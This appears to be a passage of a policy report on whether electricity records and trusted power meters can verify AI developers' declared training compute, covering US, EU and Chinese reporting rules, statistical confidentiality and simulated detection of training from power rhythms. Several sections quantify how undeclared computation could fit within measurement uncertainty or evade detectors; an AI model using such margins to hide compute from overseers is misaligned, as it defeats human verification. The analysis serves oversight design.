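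Since then, developers have reached the scale of Parshall's hypothetical run. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the same energy per operation as Grok 4, that would take 0.62 TWh. Astra probably needed less, because AI hardware becomes roughly 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. One year of improvement at that rate would reduce the figure to about 0.44 TWh.

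Outside estimates of training compute are too uncertain to check a declaration against. For several models, developers disclosed so little that Epoch AI estimated training compute from the models' performance, for instance on benchmarks.

### Measured against the American total

The round figure of 4,000 TWh for annual US electricity use fits 2023, when data centres used 176 TWh, or 4.4 per cent of the total, according to Vercellino and colleagues. It is now slightly too low. The EIA puts electricity sales at 3,975 TWh in 2024 and 4,080 TWh in 2025, an increase of 105 TWh. Adding the electricity that industrial and commercial sites generate for their own use brings consumption to about 4,200 TWh.

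| Run | TWh | Share of 2025 sales | Share of the increase in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, Epoch AI's estimate | 0.31 | 0.008% | 0.3% |
| 10²⁷ operations, Parshall's example | 0.57 | 0.014% | 0.5% |
| The same in 16-bit arithmetic | 1.15 | 0.028% | 1.1% |
| A site drawing 1 GW for 100 days | 2.4 | 0.06% | 2.3% |
| Sites drawing 10 GW for 100 days | 24 | 0.6% | 23% |

The United States uses 0.57 TWh in about an hour and a quarter. Parshall's run also lasts more than two calendar years, so it adds only 0.28 TWh to any one year's total.

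A load of 1 GW is realistic for one data centre. Epoch AI lists an Amazon site in New Carlisle, which serves Anthropic, at about 1.1 GW and 700,000 H100-equivalents. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* listed the largest site at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. With a PUE of 1.2 and 40 per cent utilisation, 2.4 TWh would be enough for about 3 × 10²⁷ 16-bit operations on H100s, or 10²⁸ 8-bit operations on GB200s.

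To find such a run in the national total, a verifier would have to know what the total would have been without it. Several ordinary sources of error are larger than 2.4 TWh:

- **The calendar.** The country uses about 11 TWh a day, and 2024 had one more day than 2025.
- **Forecasting.** An error of 3 per cent in predicting the increase in sales, not the sales themselves, would amount to about 3 TWh.
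- **Revisions.** The EIA's final figure for 2024 sales was 13 TWh above its first one.
- **Losses.** The EIA's remainder for line losses and unaccounted-for electricity was about 212 TWh in 2024.

Under the IEA's 1 per cent guideline for the statistical difference, a gap of about 40 TWh between recorded supply and use would be acceptable. That is about as much electricity as seventeen training runs of 2.4 TWh each would use. A run would not widen the gap if the utility recorded its electricity correctly.

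A training run makes up a slightly larger share of monthly electricity use than of annual use. A 1 GW site accounts for 0.2 per cent of average US demand while it runs, compared with 0.06 per cent of the year's total. But the EIA's monthly sales figures follow billing periods. If utilities read their meters one day later on average, about 11 TWh moves from one month to another, far more than the 0.7 TWh the site uses in a month.

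A separate total for data centres would not help much either. Berkeley Lab's estimate for American data centres in 2025 is about 234 TWh, and the 1 GW run would be 1 per cent of that. When the laboratory updated its report, its estimate for 2023 fell by about 8 TWh, more than three such runs would use. A total based on perfect metering would remove this modelling error, but the verifier would still have to separate one run from the growth of the whole industry.

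Utility sales also exclude on-site generation. Epoch AI says Colossus appears to have relied mainly on mobile gas turbines while xAI trained Grok 4. If the estimate of 310 GWh is right, the run therefore added at most the 0.008 per cent in the table to recorded sales.

Larger runs will be more likely to show in a national total, though by less than their growth in compute suggests. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, runs would grow from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ operations in about 17 months. The power they need has only doubled each year, partly because chips have become more efficient. Ostrovsky expects frontier training could require 10 GW by the end of the decade, probably spread over several linked data centres.

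Running at that level for 100 days would use 24 TWh, but national consumption is also growing. In Smith and colleagues' reference case for 2030, data centres use 649 TWh, or 11.8 per cent of US electricity, which implies a total of about 5,500 TWh. The run would be 0.4 per cent of that total. Consumption would have to grow by more than 200 TWh a year to reach it, so the run would be about a tenth of one year's growth. A verifier could reasonably expect to see the industry's expansion in the national figures, but not to identify the training of a single model.

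### The same runs on a smaller grid

Ireland's metered consumption was about 33 TWh in 2025, less than a hundredth of American sales. A run the size of Grok 4 would use 0.9 per cent of that, close to the IEA's 1 per cent guideline. The 1 GW site would use 7 per cent in 100 days and draw about a quarter of the country's average demand while it ran. In the United Kingdom, where supply is a little over 300 TWh, the 1 GW site would use 0.8 per cent in 100 days, more than the 0.5 per cent that DESNZ allows for a statistical difference. A run the size of Grok 4 would use only 0.1 per cent.

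If 1 per cent of annual consumption is the smallest change that a verifier can reliably notice, then a run will stand out only where consumption is less than 100 times the run's own electricity:

- about 31 TWh for a run like Grok 4
- 57 TWh for 10²⁷ operations on Parshall's assumptions, if the developer completes the run within one calendar year
- 240 TWh for a site drawing 1 GW for 100 days

The 1 per cent figure is a rule of thumb. The smallest noticeable change could be lower or higher, depending on how steady a country's consumption is and how good its records are.

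In a country with a small grid, the national total can rule out a very large new site on grid power. Ireland's metered consumption grew by about 1.2 TWh in 2025. A new customer drawing 1 GW from the grid for 100 days would have added twice that, so no such customer can have started up in Ireland that year unless other customers reduced their use by a similar amount or the meter records were wrong. In the United States, sales grew by 105 TWh, and dozens of such sites could have opened within that growth.

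The inference applies to new sites, not to training runs. A data centre rarely shuts down when a run ends, because its chips are too expensive to leave idle. The operator starts another run or uses the chips to serve customers. A 1 GW site that operates all year uses 8.8 TWh. The national total is the same whether 2.4 TWh of that went to a 100-day training run or the site never trained a model. Irish data centres used 7.7 TWh in 2025. Some of that could have shifted from web services to AI training without changing the total.

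An unexplained increase would also be ambiguous. Refineries, steel mills, metal smelters and semiconductor plants can each draw 150 MW or more, according to Parshall, which is several times the power of his hypothetical training run. If consumption in a small country rose by 0.3 TWh, a new factory would explain it as well as a new cluster would. To tell them apart, a verifier would need to know who the customer was. The grid operator would know this well before the annual statistics appear, because it has to approve a connection of that size before the customer can draw any power.

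## What records exist for single data centres, and may a verifier use them?

Utilities, grid operators and permit offices have long kept records that identify individual data centres. Data centre operators in the EU have had to report to a central database since 2024, and American agencies began to build something similar in 2026. However, much of the new reporting is for statistical purposes, and statistics laws generally forbid regulators from using a company's answers against it.

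### The EIA's survey of data centres

In March 2026 the EIA (2026) began three voluntary pilot studies, with online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies that run data centres in these places and asked each to report on at least one site. Because a company with ten sites could report on only one, the responses are enough to test a questionnaire but not to produce a total for these places.

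In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the EIA (2026) said its survey questions covered each data centre's annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, type, age, floor area, PUE, servers and cooling. Each respondent received only some of the questions. The agency planned a second round in at least three more states by the end of September, followed by a mandatory national survey.

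The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a national survey of data centres, Form EIA-872, on 27 November 2026. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the form would cover every US data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. The EIA expects about 1,400 respondents to file once a year and spend almost nine hours each on the form. The first survey, in 2027, would ask about 2026.

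A facility can be a separate building, a clearly marked part of one, or a campus whose buildings share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. An AI developer that rents space or computing time from an operator may therefore never file a return, and the operator's return would combine the developer's electricity with other tenants'.

It is not yet clear whether companies would have to answer. Voltgrid News found neither a rule on this nor a list of questions in the notice, only a reference to energy consumption and related "physical and operational characteristics". A compulsory form seems likely, because the EIA had told Warren that it planned one. The Office of Senator Warren welcomed the plan in *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026). In an earlier letter, which her office published,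 the senators argued that a 1974 law already lets the EIA demand data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption".

The public can comment until 26 January 2027. The White House's budget office then has to approve the form, and until it does, the EIA cannot penalise anyone for ignoring it.

If the final form keeps the pilots' questions, a return would give the site's total energy use and PUE, but not the share of energy used for training or the chips' utilisation. An annual total also wouldn't show how much energy a 100-day training run used.

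### Utility returns and the PJM register

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026 (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). According to 商傳媒, the Act requires the EIA to revise Form EIA-861, the utilities' annual sales return, to cover computing loads. Utilities would separately report their electricity sales to data centres, according to a Senate fact sheet cited in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026).

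Once the EIA revises the form, the United States will have a total for data centre electricity based on sellers' bills, though it will still leave out on-site generation.

The new figures could also reveal how much electricity a single data centre buys. The EIA publishes Form EIA-861 data for each utility, and a small rural utility may have only one large data centre among its customers. Unless the EIA withholds the figure for that utility, anyone will be able to look up the site's annual purchases. A verifier could then use a figure from the utility instead of the operator, without needing anyone's permission.

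PJM operates the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, including Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reports that in July 2026 PJM proposed a register of large electricity users, whose supply it could cut during shortages. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, has since approved a requirement for utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a large-load register. 商傳媒 reports that the requirement applies in PJM.

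The new curtailment rules are meant to prevent power cuts. *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* (Patel, 2026) describes them as one of several measures against a growing shortage of generating capacity. According to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026), the US Energy Department told FERC that better tracking of whether each project opens, shrinks or is cancelled would help charge the cost of new power plants to the customers who caused it.

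The register would show a verifier who the large customers are and roughly when they connected, but not how much energy they used. The threat of curtailment also gives an operator a reason to stay just below 50 MW.

### The EU database and China

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report every year. Under a Commission regulation of 2024, their operators enter the figures in a European database. They report:

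- the site's total electricity use and, separately, that of its computing equipment
- floor area, installed power, water use, waste heat and renewable energy
- the capacity of the servers and storage, and the data traffic in and out

The separate figure for computing equipment is valuable because the verifier does not have to assume a PUE. The server capacity figure is of limited help because it relies on performance ratings designed for ordinary servers, not AI chips.

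The Commission estimates that only about a third of the data centres above the limit reported in the first round, in 2024. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that an operator is hiding something.

The directive requires member states to make operators publish much of this information, except for trade secrets. However, the regulation treats each individual return as commercially confidential, and the Commission publishes only national and EU-wide totals. Each national government can see the returns from its own territory.

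China publishes little about the electricity use of single data centres, but its authorities collect a lot of data on it. Under the Energy Conservation Law, any organisation that uses more than 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year must submit an annual energy report to the government. For a data centre, that is about 81 GWh a year, or a constant draw of about 9 MW, so a large training site would easily exceed the threshold. Large new projects also go through an energy review before construction, which gives the authorities a record of planned consumption. These rules don't give a foreign verifier access to any of the records, and state-owned grid companies hold the billing records.

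### Which training sites are large enough to appear

The reporting limits differ by a factor of 100. The table shows how many operations a site at each limit could perform in one year if it ran at full power, with 40 per cent utilisation. The lower figure in each row is for H100 chips in 16-bit arithmetic, and the higher is for the newer GB200 in 8-bit. The PJM row uses a PUE of 1.2.

| Record | Size limit | Operations possible in a year at the limit |
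|---|---|---|
| EU database | 500 kW of computing equipment | 0.6–2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Form EIA-872 | 1 MW of computing equipment | 1.2–4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| PJM register | 50 MW of demand | 0.5–2 × 10²⁷ |

In one year, a single site too small for Form EIA-872 could not reach the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold used in California, New York and Illinois. The EU's 500 kW reporting limit is a little high for its own AI Act, because a site just below it with new chips could pass the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The sites these limits leave out matter little for frontier models.

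The gap in the PJM register matters because a site just under its 50 MW limit could perform about 10²⁷ operations in a year, close to the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra. Parshall's hypothetical secret run of that size would draw only 32 MW. A federal reliability standard now under consideration has the same 50 MW limit, and according to 商傳媒 it would cover only data centres that take their power at 100 kilovolts or more. Records designed for running the grid leave out sites that the grid can easily serve, regardless of what those sites compute.

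### Why statistical returns are closed to a regulator

The EIA intends to collect Form EIA-872 under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and renewed in 2018. When a federal agency promises respondents that it will use their answers only for statistics, the Act bars it from using or disclosing identifiable answers for any other purpose without the respondent's informed consent. An official who knowingly discloses them without that consent can go to prison for up to five years.

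The Act counts administrative, regulatory and law enforcement uses as non-statistical, which includes checking a developer's declared compute. Suppose an EIA statistician sees that a site used 900 GWh in a year, but its operator told an AI regulator that it used 300 GWh. The statistician may ask the company whether its return is correct, but may not tell the regulator about the mismatch.

Researchers can apply for access to confidential federal data through a single web portal. According to an EIA notice, the purpose must be "developing evidence". A verifier could perhaps commission a study of how much electricity AI data centres typically use per square metre. This might help it judge whether a company's declaration is plausible, but it could not look up that company in the data.

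Regulation 223/2009 on European statistics similarly limits confidential data collected for statistics to statistical use, unless the respondent has clearly agreed to another use. Under the sixth of the UN's Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, individual data about companies as well as people should be "strictly confidential and used exclusively for statistical purposes". China's Statistics Law also forbids using identifiable answers for non-statistical purposes.

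The EU's data centre database differs because operators report to it under energy law, not the statistics regulation. The Commission must keep the individual returns confidential, but it also enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It is unclear whether the Commission's AI Office may legally consult returns held by its energy department, though a prohibition is less obvious here than under CIPSEA.

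American law also allows the EIA to collect data under less secrecy. The agency publishes the output of individual power plants from Form EIA-923. On surveys outside CIPSEA, it warns companies in its standard terms that other federal agencies may obtain their answers for regulatory and law enforcement purposes. The EIA chose the stricter CIPSEA regime for data centres, presumably because companies answer more readily and honestly when nobody can use the answers against them. The poor response to its earlier pilot study of 50 data centres supports this concern.

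### Why agencies withhold parts of a table

A published total can reveal an individual answer even in a table without names. Statisticians therefore check each cell before publication and leave out the risky ones, a practice called cell suppression. The table shows how this works in an invented state with 31 data centres, each owned by a different company.

| Region | Data centres | Largest site (GWh) | True total (GWh) | Published total (GWh) |
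|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 14 | 120 | 900 | 900 |
| East | 2 | 300 | 500 | withheld |
| South | 6 | 2,190 | 2,400 | withheld |
| West | 9 | 110 | 600 | 600 |
| **State** | **31** | **2,190** | **4,400** | **4,400** |

East has only two data centres. If the agency published their combined electricity use of 500 GWh, the owner of the larger site could subtract its own 300 GWh and learn that its rival used 200 GWh. For this reason, agencies commonly require at least three respondents for each published figure.

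South has six respondents, but one, a 250 MW site, uses 91 per cent of the region's total. If the agency published that total, 2,400 GWh, the owner of the second-largest site could subtract its own 80 GWh and estimate the large site's use at 2,320 GWh, which is only 6 per cent too high. Many agencies withhold a cell if one respondent could estimate another's answer to within a set percentage, which they usually keep secret. An agency with a limit of 10 per cent would withhold South's total.

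If South were the only region withheld, anyone could recover its total by subtracting the other three from 4,400 GWh. The agency would then have to withhold a second region, even one whose total would be harmless to publish. Here East is already withheld, so readers can work out only that East and South together used 2,900 GWh. The best estimate any other company could make of the large site's use is now 2,600 GWh, which is 19 per cent too high.

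A verifier would ask about the large site. The published table still shows that no site in East or South used more than 2,900 GWh, which is a third above the large site's true figure. That upper limit is usable, given how uncertain utilisation is, but it is this close only because one site dominates two small regions. A state total for Virginia or Texas would combine dozens of large sites, so it wouldn't give a useful upper limit for any of them.

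Household statistics avoid most of this problem because each total combines millions of similar answers. Data centres are few, vary widely in size and usually have their own meters. The 1,400 respondents the EIA expects would average 28 per state, and many states will have far fewer because the industry is concentrated in a few places. The agency has the most reason to hide the training sites that stand out most.

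### Records outside the statistics laws

CIPSEA protects the answer that an operator gives the EIA, but it does not protect the utility's bill, the operator's copy of its own return or a turbine permit. Information about electricity use that is confidential in the EIA's files can therefore be available from another record.

| Record | What it contains | Who can normally see it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
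| Billing meter data | Energy used, often hour by hour | The customer and the utility, and others with consent or a legal order | On-site generation |
| Large-load register | Customer and size of the load | The grid operator and its members or regulators | Energy used, sites under 50 MW |
| Air and building permits | Number and size of turbines, backup generators and buildings | Usually the public | Whether and how hard the equipment ran |
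| Filings with utility regulators | Contracted demand, new lines and substations | The public, often with parts blacked out | Energy used |
| Power plant returns | Output of individual plants | The public | Plants with no grid connection |

**Billing data** is the best of these for checking training compute. It measures energy, it is detailed enough to match the dates of a training run, and it comes from a utility with no stake in what the developer declared. Privacy rules and contracts usually prevent the utility from sharing it without the customer's consent. This is a small obstacle for a declared site, because an AI law could require the operator to consent when it files its declaration. The utility could then send the hourly readings straight to the verifier, so the operator could not edit them. This would not work for an undeclared site, because its operator would have filed no declaration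 and given no consent.

The regulator could also require developers to let the EIA release their statistical returns, because CIPSEA allows disclosure with consent. If the regulator already had the bills, the returns would add little except a figure for on-site generation.

**Permits** are the most important record for that generation. Suppose a public air permit allows a data centre to run 240 MW of gas turbines. With the IEA's reliability margin of 30 to 70 per cent, the turbines would serve a load of about 140 to 185 MW. If the site ran constantly, it would use 1.2 to 1.6 TWh a year. A verifier would treat this as a rough upper range and check gas deliveries for the actual use.

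Permit records cover only the equipment for which somebody applied for a permit. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has sued xAI, alleging that the company ran gas turbines without a permit at a data centre in Mississippi, according to *The US Government Will Ask Data Centers How Much Power They Use*. If the allegation is true, adding up the permitted turbines would have underestimated the site's generating capacity.

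**Regulatory filings** can reveal a site early, because a utility often needs permission to build a substation or offer a special tariff. Both kinds of filing describe expected demand. Developers routinely request more power than they end up using, so a forecast of 500 MW is poor evidence of how much power a site used years later.

### The arguments over disclosure

American supporters of disclosure mostly care about electricity bills and pollution. Warren's office said the public needs the data to hold companies to account for their effects on local communities and for their promises to pay a fair share of utility costs. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), a pro-transparency report, also cites energy researchers who say they can't understand AI's energy use because the data is poor.

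Some legislators want to publish figures for individual sites. A Senate bill from April 2025 would have required the Environmental Protection Agency to publish them for data centres above 100 kW and to charge fees based on the sites' emissions, according to congress.wiki's *Clean Cloud Act of 2025*. The bill has not advanced since. States are writing bills too, and one from California, included in Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting*, defines a data centre as a room with more than 10 kW of densely packed computing equipment, a hundredth of the EIA's limit.

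Companies want these records kept confidential for competitive and security reasons. A rival that knows a site's electricity consumption can estimate how many chips it holds and how quickly more are arriving. An electricity supplier could use the same figures in price negotiations, which matter because electricity is one of a data centre's largest costs. Companies that rent out space have also promised their tenants confidentiality, and a detailed description of a site's power supply would help anyone planning to sabotage it. The EU accepted the commercial argument when it declared every individual return confidential.

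These arguments are stronger for recent hourly data than for old annual totals. An hourly load curve from last week could reveal when a competitor started a training run. An annual total published a year later reveals much less, particularly since Epoch AI already publishes estimates of the capacity of the largest sites.

Both sides are mainly arguing about publication, which a verifier doesn't need. It needs to see the figures of the companies it is checking, and it can keep them confidential, as tax authorities do. Confidentiality would answer most of the companies' objections about competitors. They would still object to a regulator having evidence against them, but legislators who require a declaration have already decided that the regulator may check it.

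CIPSEA rules out this middle course for the EIA's returns. Changing that later would be difficult, because the Act protects data that companies have already supplied under a promise of confidentiality. If American lawmakers want Form EIA-872 to support checks on AI developers, they would have to decide this before the first companies file in 2027. The statistics might then be worse, since operators who fear a regulator have more reason to delay or answer vaguely. Requiring operators to release their billing data would avoid this trade-off and give the verifier hourly readings from the utility instead of one annual figure from the operator.

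## What can a trusted meter at a declared data centre prove?

A utility's hourly billing data leaves out on-site generation and averages out changes in power use within the hour. A verifier with its own meters can cover every source of supply and take several readings a second. The verifier would have to estimate the amount of computation from the total energy used over weeks or months, but second-to-second changes in power may show whether that computation was training.

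### Why energy per operation varies

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a chip's power draw with a simple equation:

P = rF + P₀

Here P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy per operation. P₀ is the power that does not depend on the arithmetic, such as idle draw and cooling. If r and P₀ were fixed, a verifier could subtract P₀ from the meter reading and divide by r to get F.

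Suppose a chip draws 300 watts and P₀ is 80 watts. The chip is performing 200 trillion operations per second if each operation takes 1.10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), but only 100 trillion if each takes 2.19 picojoules. Kimpson and colleagues measured both energies per operation on the same chip, an NVIDIA A100, in the same 16-bit number format.

Chips use energy for arithmetic because transistors switch on and off, so r depends on how many of them switch for each operation and at what voltage. Four things change it:

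- **Number format.** On the A100, 32-bit operations took 13.5 times as much energy as 8-bit ones.
- **The numbers themselves.** Some values make more transistors switch than others, which changed r by a factor of up to 1.9.
- **Where the data is stored.** This made a difference of only 4 per cent in the tests, but it would probably matter much more for work that mainly moves data around.
- **Voltage.** A chip raises its voltage along with its clock speed. The platform did not let the researchers control the clock, so they estimated a factor of about 1.5 from general knowledge of chips.

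The overhead P₀ also varies. The idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing. Allowing 5 per cent for measurement error widens the range to 60–101 watts.

A verifier who knows the number format is therefore still uncertain about r by a factor of two, and the overhead adds further uncertainty. In the model, r and P₀ can change at any moment within their ranges, so only the total energy matters and faster sampling does not reduce the uncertainty.

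### The bound β

Kimpson and colleagues express the remaining uncertainty as β, the largest amount of undeclared computation the verifier cannot rule out from the power record, divided by the most the machine could have computed in the same period in the declared number format. If β is 0.5, undeclared work equal to half that maximum could have run without making the power reading too high to be consistent with the declaration.

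The test works in one direction only. Undeclared work adds energy, so the verifier calculates the most that the declared work could honestly have used and looks for readings above it. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the operator declares 42 per cent of that, or 131 trillion, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The declared work needs between 144 and 287 watts.
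2. With the overhead, an honest reading could be anywhere from 204 to 388 watts, so the verifier has to accept anything up to 388.
3. If the declared work and the overhead really needed only 204 watts, 184 watts are unaccounted for.
4. The cheapest operations in the experiments took 0.51 picojoules each. At that price, 184 watts would pay for 361 trillion operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit maximum.

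This is the worst case, β = 1.16. β can exceed 1 because the operations that use the least energy are 8-bit, which the chip can perform twice as fast.

The bound depends on how much work the operator declares. At 100 per cent of capacity β is zero, because the declared work leaves no time for anything else. For a chip declared idle, the formula still gives 0.26, because idle power varies so much. β peaks at 42 per cent, which is inconvenient because real training runs typically achieve 20 to 60 per cent of a chip's maximum rate. Throughout that range β is at least 0.69.

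The 1.16 figure is deliberately pessimistic. It sets every unknown to the value in its range that most favours a dishonest operator, although a real schedule may not be able to reach all of those values at once. The operations that used the least energy also came from artificial test calculations that produce nothing useful. To find out how much could pass in practice, Kimpson and colleagues compared an honest run with a dishonest one that used the same energy. Undeclared work of up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity passed the test. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

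Both figures depend on three assumptions: nobody has tampered with the meter, the declared work ran, and it ran in the declared format. A power record can't establish any of them. If the declared work never ran, the energy allowed for it could have been used for something else.

### How the bound falls from 1.16 to 0.059

More information or stronger assumptions make β smaller. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

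| What the verifier knows or assumes | β |
|---|---|
| The power record, and that the declared work ran in the declared format | 1.16 |
| How much energy the declared work takes, from running it again at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Any undeclared work resembles two language-model calculations that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

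Running the declared work again replaces the range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules with a measured value. Estimating how many undeclared operations the spare energy could power then requires an assumption about the type of work. The two language-model calculations used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, five times as much as the least energy-intensive artificial ones. If the undeclared work resembles the language-model calculations, the same spare energy could power only a fifth as many operations.

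No verifier could reach 0.059 today. Even after the re-run, β stays at about 1 unless the verifier knows the clock speed, and hence the voltage, at which the operator's chips ran. The chip could report its own clock speed, the operator could lock it, or a sensor beside the rack could detect it from the chip's electromagnetic emissions, but Kimpson and colleagues consider none of these methods ready for use.

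The verifier's hardware also has to behave like the operator's. Results from several A100s agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent, and the 0.34 in the table allows for a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation. A difference of 0.2 picojoules would raise that figure to about 0.54. Chips from different makers might differ by that much, but nobody has measured the difference.

These results come from a single chip's own sensor, which a real verifier could not trust because the operator's software reads it. An external meter would also record power-supply losses and cooling energy, which would add to the uncertainty in P₀ and raise β. Kimpson and colleagues give no version of the bound for a whole data centre, where the operator can divide the declared work among thousands of chips in many ways.

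### What this means for a declaration

If the single-chip figures did apply to a whole cluster, a verifier could compare them with the legal thresholds. A cluster of 25,000 A100s can perform at most 1.3 × 10²⁶ 16-bit operations in 200 days. With β at 1.16, the power record would be consistent with up to 1.6 × 10²⁶ undeclared operations, sixteen times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. With β at 0.059, the limit would be 8 × 10²⁴, so the verifier could rule out a second model above that threshold.

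Now suppose the developer used the cluster for one training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, declared only 9 × 10²⁴, and declared no other work. The declaration accounts for 7 per cent of the cluster's capacity, and at that share β is about 0.40. The record is therefore consistent with up to 5.4 × 10²⁵ undeclared operations, more than the 4.1 × 10²⁵ the developer left out, so the verifier could not be sure of catching the false figure.

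The verifier would catch the missing operations by assuming that any undeclared training used 16-bit arithmetic. Kimpson and colleagues consider this reasonable for a frontier model, because they do not think pre-training one in 8-bit integers is viable. The most efficient 16-bit operations took 0.76 picojoules each, which reduces the room for undeclared operations to 3.6 × 10²⁵. But if the same cluster had also served users, the declared share would be higher, and the missing operations could again fit within the uncertainty.

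Larger sites are harder to check against a fixed threshold, because β is a share of capacity. The Amazon site in New Carlisle, with 700,000 H100-equivalents, could perform 2.2 × 10²⁸ 16-bit operations in a year at its maximum rate. 5.9 per cent of that is 1.3 × 10²⁷, which is more than the reported training compute of GPT-6 Astra. To rule out an undeclared run of 10²⁶ operations there, the verifier would need a β below 0.005.

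Meters can also be used to count chip-hours, the total time that chips were active, which avoids converting energy into operations. Baker and colleagues suggest making this count and comparing it with the chip-hours that the declared work should have needed. A run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation takes about 70 million chip-hours. If the meters showed 100 million, the other 30 million would be enough for another 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

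This replaces uncertainty about energy with uncertainty about utilisation. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume a high utilisation, so that an operator can't gain unrecorded computation by being more efficient than expected. But if the verifier assumed 50 per cent and an honest developer achieved 40, about 14 million of the 70 million chip-hours would look unexplained. They suggest helping such a developer improve its efficiency, or basing the assumption on what similar clusters have achieved. They expect such methods to suit an agreement that can tolerate a fairly small share of undeclared computing.

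### The rhythm of training

In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time, pause to exchange results, and then compute again. Each round takes about a second, and the chips draw less power during the exchange. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI data centres, a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while exchanging results.

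*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models these swings to study their effect on the grid. In the model, computing takes up 55 to 80 per cent of each round, and power falls by only about 30 per cent in between. Inference can make power fluctuate just as much, but users' requests start and finish at different times, so the fluctuations normally have no steady rhythm.

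Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used this model to test whether a meter for a whole facility could pick out training. They simulated a data centre in which one main job accounted for 90 per cent of peak power, alongside eight small training and fine-tuning jobs. In half of the simulated recordings the main job was training, and in the other half it was inference. Their detector takes a five-minute recording and does the following:

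1. It divides the recording into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. In each piece, it measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz).
3. It looks for a strong oscillation that continues from piece to piece and changes frequency only slowly.
4. It raises an alarm if this oscillation stands out more than in 99 per cent of the recordings where the main job was inference.

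The detector has to follow a changing frequency because every chip waits for the slowest one, so an overheated chip or a congested link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. A simpler test for one fixed frequency found 98 per cent of the training runs when the frequency was steady, but only 59 per cent when it drifted slightly. The new detector found at least 96 per cent at every level of drift, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

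That false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute recording, and a day contains 288 of them. A site that only served users would therefore set off about three false alarms a day, so a single alarm is weak evidence of a training run. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a method that combines evidence from successive recordings. It raised a false alarm on only 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a main training run. When an operator tried to avoid detection, the detector missed up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but a full day of observation still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs.

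### How often the meter must take a reading

The detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 per cent. It fell to 32 per cent when the meter took 20 readings a second but averaged each over a full second, because this combines the high and low parts of the cycle. Many meters filter out fast changes before sampling, and such a meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole frequency range.

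These are modest requirements for an instrument, but they are far beyond what electricity statistics record:

| Record | Readings in a year | Training rounds averaged into each reading |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's meter at 2 Hz | 63 million | Half a round |
| Hourly billing data | 8,760 | 3,600 |
| Monthly bill | 12 | 2.6 million |
| Annual statistical return | 1 | 32 million |

An hourly reading averages power use over thousands of training rounds, and no later analysis can recover the rhythm of those rounds from it. A law that gives a regulator access to billing data therefore provides energy totals, but not the rhythm that could help show whether a site was training.

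### What an alarm would show

An alarm shows that something at the site has a steady rhythm like that of training. Kimpson and colleagues tested several other loads with this rhythm, including a repeating calculation unrelated to AI, a power controller and inference requests arriving at regular intervals. Their classifiers labelled at least 97 per cent of the recordings of each as training. Some ordinary inference may also look periodic, such as when an operator runs a large batch of test questions through a model. At a site declared as inference-only, an alarm would therefore justify an inspection but would not prove a violation.

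At a site where training is allowed, the rhythm reveals less. It may help the verifier check when a declared run began and ended, and the run's duration is one factor in the compute calculation. It does not identify the model or show how many operations the run used. If a developer trained two models one after the other and declared only one, both runs would produce the same kind of rhythm, so the verifier would have to notice that training lasted longer than the declaration explains.

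The main weakness of these results is that they come from simulations. Ko and Zhu based their model on published measurements, and it agreed broadly with public power records and the experience of data-centre engineers. They could not test it in detail because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary. The inference model has less support, because Kimpson and colleagues built it themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. They set the alarm threshold using simulated inference, so a real site whose inference is more regular could have a false-alarm rate much higher than 1 per cent.

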